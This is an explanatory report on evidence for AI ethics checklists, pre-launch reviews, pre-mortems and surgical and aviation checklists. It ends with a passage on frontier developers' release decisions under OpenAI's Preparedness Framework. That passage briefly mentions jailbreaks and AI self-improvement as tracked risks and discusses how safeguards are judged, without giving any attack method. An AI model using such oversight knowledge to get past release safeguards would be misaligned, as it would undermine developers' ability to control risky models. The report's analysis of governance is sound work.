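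People who speak up may get little credit for it. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Fairness work often fell to a few motivated people who wrote guides and ran workshops, sometimes in their spare time. Most companies ignored this work in annual evaluations. A review that depends on such volunteers will probably get worse when they burn out or change jobs.

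### Rating alone before talking

Teams can protect quieter colleagues by collecting everyone's opinion before anyone speaks. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Making the Right Thing* with 15 professionals in four teams. Each team considered six ideas for educational products, including a system that grades teachers and one that watches students for signs of cheating.

Each person first rated an idea alone, answering high, medium or low to 15 questions about its value, feasibility, cost and potential harms. They added brief reasons and marked the idea "Keeper", "Maybe" or "Showstopper". A colour-coded sheet then showed the ratings side by side. A facilitator focused the discussion on the biggest disagreements, and the team placed the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

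All four teams judged the teacher-grading and cheating-detection systems to be high-risk and low-benefit. They tended to agree quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, because the people who pay for a product are often not the people it helps. Some participants also improved the ideas. One suggested that an automatic essay marker show teachers example essays for comparison instead of giving scores.

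Suppose four people separately rate the risk that users become harmfully attached to the companion chatbot. Three choose "low", and the head of customer support chooses "high" because several users have written that they can't sleep without talking to it. In an open meeting, the head of support might hear three confident colleagues dismiss the risk and not raise the concern. With separate ratings, the "high" and the reason for it are already on the sheet when the discussion starts. The team should discuss that rating instead of averaging it with the others, since the head of support is the one who reads the users' messages.

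The study is only weak evidence that the method works. The participants were pretending to work for a fictional company, so their own products and careers were not at stake. Every group did the separate ratings, so the researchers couldn't tell how much difference those ratings made. Participants also had only 15 minutes to rate three ideas on 15 questions each, which left about 20 seconds per rating, including any comments.

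Jung and colleagues designed the method for use long before release, when teams are choosing what to build, but a team could use it again just before launch. In either case, someone senior has to take the result seriously. Participants who had helped choose products at work said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas.

### What makes a review hard to ignore

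A data scientist in the study by Deng and colleagues wrote a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. The company already required every team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product. The data scientist's team worked with the privacy team to add fairness questions to that assessment, and product teams then had to answer them before they could launch.

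Teams had to answer the new questions because they were part of a compulsory process, so nobody had to persuade each team that fairness mattered. But a compulsory form doesn't guarantee good answers. The data scientist saw the arrangement as a compromise and wanted leadership to give fairness work its own resources.

Alves finds that teams give the lowest priority to reviews with no launch or other event attached, so a deadline helps. But a review just before launch leaves little time for a redesign. The companion chatbot's team could delete the line about loneliness in five minutes, but a reliable age check might take three months. If the company has already announced a launch for next Friday, the team will probably decide to accept teenage users. It would be better to hold one review before anyone sets the date, when the team can still easily add three months to the plan, and a second before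 launch to check that the team did what it promised.

Written answers help most when they also record decisions to accept a risk. After Alves's reviews, managers get an email describing what the reviewers found, but not which problems the developers chose to leave alone. Adding a name and a reason for each of those decisions would take a few minutes. It would also make people more careful, because few managers want to be named as accepting a known risk, such as use by teenagers, in a record that a newspaper might publish.

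Reviewers whose bonuses depend on the launch are not independent, even if they work on another team. A review is also not very independent if the product team decides whether it needs one. That is a good reason to base the decision on factual questions, as Microsoft does, and to check a sample of the answers. Reviewers also need to know the product well enough to recognise an evasive answer, so someone completely unfamiliar with it may be a poor choice.

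Someone has to be able to block a release, as teams at one company came to do over accessibility. But that power also gives developers a reason to hide problems. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to help developers through most of the process and send only serious, unresolved risks to a named executive who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. The company should treat hiding a problem as much worse than delaying a release.

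Teams can easily lose track of concerns that are still open at launch. Madaio and colleagues found that teams generally monitored things like revenue and speed after launch, but not fairness, even when they had checked fairness before release. Each open concern therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a condition that would trigger action. For the chatbot, the entry might read: "The head of product accepts the risk of teenage users until 1 March. If we don't have a working age check by then, we stop taking new sign-ups."

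## Do reflective checklists change what AI teams notice and decide?

Open questions can help people list more possible harms, at least in short exercises, but one written guide did not change how many they could list afterwards. The evidence that reflection changes what people build is weaker, and much of it is self-reported. None of the main studies followed products after release, so they can't show whether checklists reduce harm.

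Noticing a risk, changing the product, and changing the effect on users are three separate outcomes. The companion chatbot's team could list forty risks and fix none of them. It could also delete the line about loneliness and find that users become just as attached to the chatbot.

### Listing more harms, or better ones

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested structured discussion in ten workshops with 54 people. Six of the ten teams played the developers of Salieri, a fictional companion chatbot, and listed its benefits, its risks and ways to reduce those risks. Two used a method called the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping, and two had a free discussion that started from a blank board. Only one team in each pair had an AI assistant.

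In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a trend in the middle of a board and asks what would happen next. Here the trend was that companion chatbots become mainstream. The team writes the answers that everyone finds plausible in a ring around the trend. It then asks the same question about each answer to make a second ring, and repeats this to make a third. For example, people might chat with a companion every night, which leads them to see their friends less, which leads local clubs to close because nobody comes.

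In Empathy Mapping, the team first picks two people the product affects, one easy to relate to and one not, and writes down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. A widower might say the chatbot is just a bit of fun, think it is the only one who listens to him, and feel ashamed of that. The team then marks the harmful entries and restates them as risks.

Neither method is a checklist like ALTAI, but both put a fixed set of open questions to a team. Five raters, whom the researchers recruited online from people working in law or AI engineering, scored each idea. These are the average scores for the chatbot's risks:

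| Score | Free discussion | Futures Wheel (rings 1 / 2 / 3) | Empathy Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.69 / 3.55 / 3.32 | 4.03 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.51 / 4.48 / 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.40 / 3.44 / 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Specific to this product (1–3) | 1.84 | 1.91 / 1.81 / 1.69 | 2.01 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.79 | 1.83 / 1.71 / 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Easy to engage with (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.67 / 3.57 / 3.49 | 3.83 |

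Empathy Mapping did best on every measure. The Futures Wheel's scores for risks don't support the clear advantage that Govers and colleagues report for structured methods in general. Its risks were slightly more severe than those from free discussion, but less plausible in every ring. Free discussion also led to more effective mitigations (3.56 out of 5) than any ring of the wheel (3.41 to 3.52). Empathy Mapping scored 3.81.

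A consequence three steps away is bound to look uncertain, so a low plausibility score isn't always a bad sign. A team may still want to hear about that consequence before launch.

The experiment's main weakness is its size. Each combination of method and AI assistance had only one chatbot team, so one perceptive participant could account for a good result. The scores by method cover 256 chatbot risks, while the comparison with and without AI covers only 176, so the scores by method also seem to include five earlier workshops held while the researchers were still designing the assistant. Even with those workshops, each method's scores come from only three or four teams.

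The AI assistant sat beside the shared board. It offered hints, suggested related risks, grouped similar ideas and looked up real incidents. An earlier version volunteered an idea every few minutes, which participants found intrusive, so the final version waited for someone to ask. The chatbot teams that had it produced more risks, and raters scored those risks higher on most measures:

| Chatbot risks | Without AI | With AI |
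|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 80 | 96 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 |
| Specific to this product (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Easy to engage with (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.76 |

Overall, the teams with the AI assistant listed 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations. But only 16 of the 79 extra items were risks, while 39 were benefits. The assistant also helped much less with the experiment's other product, a system for allocating kidneys for transplant. For that product, the assistant raised the scores for how specific the risks were and how effective the mitigations were, but made little difference to the rest.

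The researchers also noticed that people tended to suggest more systemic or slower-developing risks, while the AI mostly suggested risks from the model's capabilities. Slow risks matter a lot for a companion chatbot, so a team would be wise to write its own list before asking an assistant to add to it. Several participants preferred this order. One participant noticed that people became less critical of the tool's suggestions when short of time.

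### A written guide against an interactive tool

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) studied individuals rather than teams. Their tool, *Farsight*, is for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. Given a prompt, it shows news reports about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm it might do. The prompt writer can edit these suggestions and add new ones.

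Such people may need the help. Before building the final tool, the researchers interviewed ten people at Google who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

In the main experiment, 42 people at Google first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three aids to use on a second product: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide. Finally, participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The written guide was the closest thing in the experiment to a reflective checklist, because it combined questions from Microsoft's harm-modelling method with a list of 20 types of harm.

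On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last exercise than in the first. Those who had used the Lite version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer.

This is a poor result for written lists, but the guide may still have taught people something. More of its users went on to consider high-stakes uses and people whom the product would affect indirectly, and several described the list of harms as a "mental checklist". Three of its users listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards, perhaps because the guide had tired them out. The last exercise came soon after people used the tools, so the experiment can't show how either tool would affect a team that used it for months. Wang and colleagues also tested whether each group had improved, but not whether one had improved more than another.

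The experiment provides less evidence about quality. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly in any group, but the seven raters hardly agreed with each other, so the researchers could easily have missed a real change. The raters' agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the seven also co-authored the study, although they rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them.

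Still, counting what people can do after an exercise is much more informative than asking whether they found it useful. In *PerspectiveCoach* (2026), developers gave an AI reflection tool an average of 4.74 out of 5 for helping them consider other perspectives. That is encouraging for getting developers to use the tool, but people can enjoy reflecting and miss the same risks as before.

### Changing decisions

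Reading a set of principles may do very little. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. In one, a developer could copy data onto a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. About half the participants, chosen at random, read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The others read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards.

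The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals, but this doesn't prove that the code has no effect. On a dilemma about collecting user data, for instance, 8 of the 29 students who read the code chose one option, compared with 15 of the 34 who didn't read it. That gap could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Participants also had to choose between two actions or say they were unsure, and what they said they would do may differ from what they would do at work.

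The experiment is better evidence against giving people principles than against asking them questions, because the code didn't require anyone to apply it to a product or write down a reason that a colleague could dispute.

Real cases may be more persuasive. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while the other students were more likely to agree to it. But students who remember a corporate scandal may have been more cautious to begin with, and they were not randomly assigned to learn about it.

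*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a more direct test of stories, with practitioners who weren't already advocates of responsible AI (RAI). Some received "sticky" stories, which were meant to engage them, and others received baseline stories. The first group reflected on its stories more, while the second only skimmed. Readers of the sticky stories later described specific changes to their work, particularly in how they collected data and checked its quality. These changes were self-reported, and some participants had changed nothing or had only vague plans.

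A checklist could borrow this idea with little effort. The chatbot company could pair the question about harmful attachment with a short account of a real user who came to depend on a similar product.

### Stanford's condition for research funding

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before a major AI funding programme there would release their money. Researchers first wrote at least a page about the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then explained how they would design the research to reduce those risks. At least two members of a panel drawn from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science read each statement.

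The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a further response on all 6 large proposals and 10 of the smaller ones, 3 of which it sent back more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

On 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers hadn't mentioned. This is some of the best evidence that outside readers notice things a team leaves out, because it compares what the team wrote with what the readers added. It doesn't show how important the added issues were, and some were matters, such as participants' consent, that a university's ordinary ethics board should already cover.

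Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked for a further response. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer, whose project used sensors in buildings to study well-being, said the team might "flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later.

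The panel's questions also led to specific promises. For example, after the panel asked whether schools might use AI tutors to replace teachers, the team developing the tutors promised to design them for use with a teacher in the room.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the researchers' attitudes before the review are unknown. A few had applied to the programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The review's creators also wrote the evaluation. Researchers may not have kept the promises they made to obtain funding. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging to ask for updates in the researchers' annual reports, which would be a good way to check.

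The review does suggest that a written answer can work because the team knows someone will read it. One researcher described a team that spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology, before getting any feedback from the panel that would read its statement, because it didn't want to be embarrassed by missing something obvious.

In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, much as the companion chatbot's team did with the risk of teenage users. The organisers therefore added a requirement that researchers explain what they would do about each risk.

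### What people change when nobody is checking

The most useful recent evidence on whether work changes comes from academic publishing. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. The papers had been rejected or withdrawn, and new versions had then been published or submitted elsewhere. The researchers compared 446 pairs of versions by hand.

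| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some authors in the last group had removed details that could identify people, and others had added safety tests or restricted access to their data. Authors in the middle group had made changes such as expanding the discussion of possible harms, but had left the research as it was.

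The 17% doesn't measure how often a flag changes research, because some of these authors might have made the same changes anyway, and the researchers had no comparable set of unflagged papers. Authors who dropped a project because of a flag wouldn't appear in the data. Reviewers' flags also differ from a checklist, since they come from someone else and usually arrive after most of the work is done.

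The study is still a good reason to be careful with Stanford's 58%. People who revise their wording may sincerely feel that a review influenced them. If Nishi and colleagues had surveyed the authors instead of examining their papers, they might have found far more influence.

They also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, when the reviewers no longer had a say. Similarly, a product team can promise an age check to get its launch approved, but it will have much less reason to keep that promise after launch unless the reviewers can revisit it.

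The researchers want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. The equivalent for a product would be to start each release form with the promises from the previous one.

### The "tick-box" criticism

The best-known objection to ethics checklists is that people tick the boxes and stop thinking. Prégent and Grinbaum describe two versions of it. First, a fixed list can't replace ethical judgement, because the right questions depend on the situation. A surveillance camera, for example, calls for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. Second, people who finish the list may believe they have met every ethical requirement. Participants in the fairness checklist study by Madaio and colleagues feared this too.

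Prégent and Grinbaum reply that a list can start a discussion rather than end it. They use theirs to help people who don't know where to begin. Its set of questions is deliberately incomplete. Groups of up to seven people debate them, add their own and decide which issues are most serious. The groups don't have to find every possible problem, because no real team would have time to deal with them all.

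This answers the first version of the criticism well but the second only partly, because people can also come away from a lively discussion overconfident, and Prégent and Grinbaum haven't tested whether their method prevents that.

The brainstorming experiment gives some reason for concern. The chatbot teams with an AI assistant listed more risks than the others, yet they reported less anxiety about being responsible for the product (1.77 out of 5, compared with 2.47) and more comfort with using it or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74, compared with 1.97). Govers and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and the teams' reaction may have been reasonable, since they had also listed more benefits and mitigations. But they had only written the mitigations on a board, which did not make Salieri any safer.

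Replacing checkboxes with written answers doesn't solve the problem either. After the panel asked one Stanford researcher for several rounds of answers, the researcher said the last round felt like "busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the research. A more useful rule would be to end each discussion by asking what the team will now do differently. The team could answer "nothing" if it gave a reason and someone outside the team read it.

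### Less harm after release

A team can list many harms and still miss the ones that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers foresee with harms recorded in the news. System failures and bias accounted for about 81% of the risks that developers reported but only 51% of the recorded harms, so developers' reports underrepresented other kinds of harm.

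Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks researchers foresaw but 4% of the harms in the news. The researchers could still be right, because a reporter can easily write about a chatbot that insults a customer but would find it much harder to trace a gradual loss of jobs to one model.

A checklist that asks about misuse and the people affected might correct the developers' bias towards technical failures, but the comparison doesn't test this. It also doesn't show whether developers who foresaw a harm prevented it.

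A company could test the effect of a reflective checklist by randomly assigning some product teams to use one and others to follow the usual process, then counting serious incidents after launch. Someone outside the teams would have to count the incidents, because thinking about harms may lead the checklist teams to notice and report more of them.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 4% of launches normally lead to a serious incident and the checklist would reduce this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 5,300 launches in each group. Even Microsoft, which does nearly 2,500 reviews a year, would need more than four years. If the checklist halved the rate to 2%, about 1,140 launches in each group would be enough, which Microsoft could manage in a year.

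Most AI companies launch far fewer products than that, so they would have to pool their results or count less serious problems, such as complaints and emergency fixes. Researchers have been able to compare deaths and complications with and without surgical checklists partly because hospitals perform enough operations.

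## What do checklists in surgery and aviation show?

Surgical checklists probably save some lives, but the benefit was much smaller when a whole Canadian province adopted them than in the first famous study. Most items on these checklists confirm known steps, so even the good results are weak evidence that open-ended questions help. The pre-mortem is closer to a reflective checklist. It helps people list more reasons for failure, but researchers have rarely checked whether the projects then turned out better.

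### The surgical checklist's three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud in three pauses:

- **Sign in**, before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that someone has marked the right part of the body, and ask about allergies and the risk of heavy bleeding.
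- **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, the anaesthesia staff and nurses raise their own concerns, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms that no needle, sponge or instrument is missing, and the team discusses what could go wrong during recovery.

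Most of these items are facts that someone can check by looking. A few, such as the surgeon's account of unexpected steps, are open-ended and require more than a tick.

### The study in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward, in the same operating rooms. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at every hospital, and the overall improvement remained statistically significant when the researchers left out any one hospital.

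Better timing of antibiotics explains part of this. The share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. At one hospital the share rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

At another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff carried out all six of the safety steps the study tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. The introductions and briefings that the checklist also required may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar with and without an observer in the room, but this doesn't rule the effect out, because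 staff at every hospital knew they were taking part.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Besides providing the checklist, the researchers told the hospitals where their care fell short, trained the local teams and visited each site, and a full-time data collector followed the patients.

### The study in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months before it adopted a checklist with three months after, excluding the three months immediately on either side of adoption.

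| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |
| Patients who went home the same day (before) | 10% | 61% |
| Source of data on complications | Patients' charts and clinical staff | Administrative records |

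Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. For deaths, two slightly different models gave P values of 0.13 and 0.07, both above the usual limit of 0.05.

The checklists may still have had a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes a near-halving like the one in the first study. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to roughly 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes of conversation per operation.

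### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really carry out the checklist. After June 2010, the hospitals themselves consistently reported compliance of at least 98% across the province. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations. For those patients, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist. Patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better than before. Most of this gap may be due to how urgent the cases were rather than how fully teams completed the checklist. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery is more likely to skip items, and that patient is more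 likely to die anyway.

Training may also matter. Apart from the WHO study, the studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist, so the difference was one of degree.

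Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since most were having minor operations. In the first study's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which wasn't statistically significant either. But low risk can't be the whole explanation, because deaths among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

Finally, the early results may overstate the benefit of checklists. Thousands of hospitals have adopted them, and some would have improved by chance. Urbach and colleagues point out that those hospitals are more likely to publish their results. Ontario's figures largely avoid this problem because they cover nearly all surgery in the province.

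Later reviews haven't settled the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), all of which linked the WHO checklist to fewer deaths and complications. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated overall confidence in the results as "critically low". The checklist probably helps, but a hospital that is simply told to use it should expect a much smaller benefit than the 2009 figures suggest.

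### Pilots' checklists

Pilots use a short normal checklist at a particular moment, such as just before take-off. With most items, the crew confirms that it has already done something, such as setting the wing flaps. The pilots know the right answer and can see at once whether the aircraft matches it.

Even so, people disagree about what to include. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes two approaches. One is to list everything, in order to verify that the aircraft is set up correctly. The other is to keep the list shorter because people get bored and distracted, which means someone has to choose which items are critical. AI teams face the same choice in choosing between ALTAI's hundred-odd questions and Doteveryone's three.

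Much of the case for cockpit checklists comes from accident investigations. In their field study *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener note that investigators often cite a crew's failure to use a checklist properly, or at all, as a major contributing factor. These findings are useful evidence of how checklists fail, but they can't show how many accidents checklists prevent, because flights that land safely aren't investigated.

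Better design solves only some of these failures. NASA's research found faults in the printed lists, but also social reasons why pilots misused or skipped them, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023). Trained pilots sometimes skip checklists even though their own lives depend on them, so a product team close to a launch will be tempted to skip a checklist meant to protect other people.

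### The pre-mortem

A surgical or cockpit checklist works best when experts already know what usually goes wrong, whereas a pre-mortem is for finding problems that nobody has listed. Klein (2007) describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

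A pre-mortem makes criticism part of the task. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software to help the military plan air campaigns. One member, who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting, said during the pre-mortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

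#### The 30% claim

According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The experiment is the source of the figure in Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

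The difference matters because a team that would have thought of ten reasons might now think of thirteen, and the extra three could be good or bad. To show that people identified reasons *correctly*, researchers would have to wait for the outcome and compare the reasons with it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* repeats the mistake in medical research. It cites the 1989 study for a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which is an even stronger claim than Klein's.

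#### Later experiments

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic. As Collins summarises the results, a pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. Students who did the pre-mortem also regained the most confidence once they had thought of solutions.

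A smaller experiment gave a similar result. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a university's response to a possible security breach. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or those who did an unrelated task.

Lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident. A team that loses confidence in a good plan is worse off. Nobody carried out the plans in these experiments, so the results can't show whose confidence was justified.

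A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges rated the results. Teams that held a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at finding the risks that had surprised people in the real project behind the exercise. This is the best evidence for the method because the judges could compare the teams' lists with what had actually happened, although only for one project.

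A team can make a good list of risks and still not change its plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Teams commonly worried that their game was too complicated, but few simplified it.

### What carries over to AI release

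A surgical team pauses before the first cut, when it is still easy to stop, and the nurse has a set turn to speak. An AI team could pause in the same way before release and have the person with the least power speak first.

They can also copy the short list of facts. On launch day, the companion chatbot's team could confirm that it is releasing the version it tested, that the on-call engineer can shut it down, and that someone has deleted the line about loneliness. These items suit a checklist because a colleague can check each one in a minute. The company should also have an outsider sit in on some of the reviews, since Ontario's experience suggests that a completion rate of nearly 100% may be a very poor measure of what teams do.

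The evidence for benefits applies much less well to AI releases. The WHO's experts could choose steps already known to work, such as giving antibiotics at the right time, which earlier studies had found reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. Hospitals could then count deaths and complications within 30 days. AI teams have few precautions with such a strong record, and harm from something like emotional dependence may take months to appear. The surgical checklist also starts after the decision to operate, so it doesn't cover whether the patient needs surgery. The surgical studies therefore didn't test the kind of question a reflective checklist includes about whether to release a product.

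A checklist of known hazards may do little to prevent others. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*, which reviews earlier research, reports that the WHO checklist reduced complications it targeted, such as wound infections, but not blood clots in deep veins, which it didn't target. A checklist for AI could leave out many hazards. In a survey of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several doubted that developers could accurately forecast a model's capabilities before building it. By release, though, a team can at least test the finished model.

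AI teams can learn from past failures, as airlines do from accidents. *RiskLens* (2026) describes tools that bring recorded harms into the design process, including BLIP, which extracts and categorises the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. But a new model may fail in ways no article has described. Other industries, such as nuclear power, use structured techniques to analyse risks that have not yet occurred. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that these techniques are not yet widely used for AI.

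A pre-mortem is an easy way to start, and the chatbot company could include one in a review before anyone sets a launch date.

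## How do frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model?

Frontier AI developers test a new model for a short list of catastrophic risks, add safeguards if it comes near a capability threshold, and then have a few senior people decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Test scores strongly influence the decision, but under the published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, no score alone determines whether a model is released. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published no numerical limit for the two most important decisions, which were how dangerous the model was at hacking and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

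### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has six steps:

1. Choose the threats. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new compared with what older tools allowed and either immediate or impossible to put right. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
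2. Set the thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.
3. Test the model. Automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", which are scores that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Experts can follow up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies.
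4. Choose the safeguards. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, pick safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure them and what result is good enough.
5. Review the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
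6. Decide. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse it.

OpenAI's advisory group has less power than its place in the procedure suggests. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make a decision without the group. Only the board can overrule the leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports to help it decide whether to do so.

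Indicative thresholds determine how closely a model is examined. If every score is below its threshold, the advisory group may conclude without further investigation that the model isn't High or Critical. If any score is above its threshold, the group can still order a deep dive before deciding. OpenAI describes the result as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

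The standard for safeguards is looser. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this phrase as so vague that it would fit any level of danger. That is a fair criticism of the published framework, which lists things OpenAI could measure, such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but gives no values. Staff are supposed to set a limit for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have a stricter internal standard, but outsiders can't check a release against it.

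Who does the testing also matters. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's framework assigns duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, but doesn't guarantee the size or independence of the staff who prepare their evidence.

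The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework appears to be the latest. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, for reasons largely related to Astra.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

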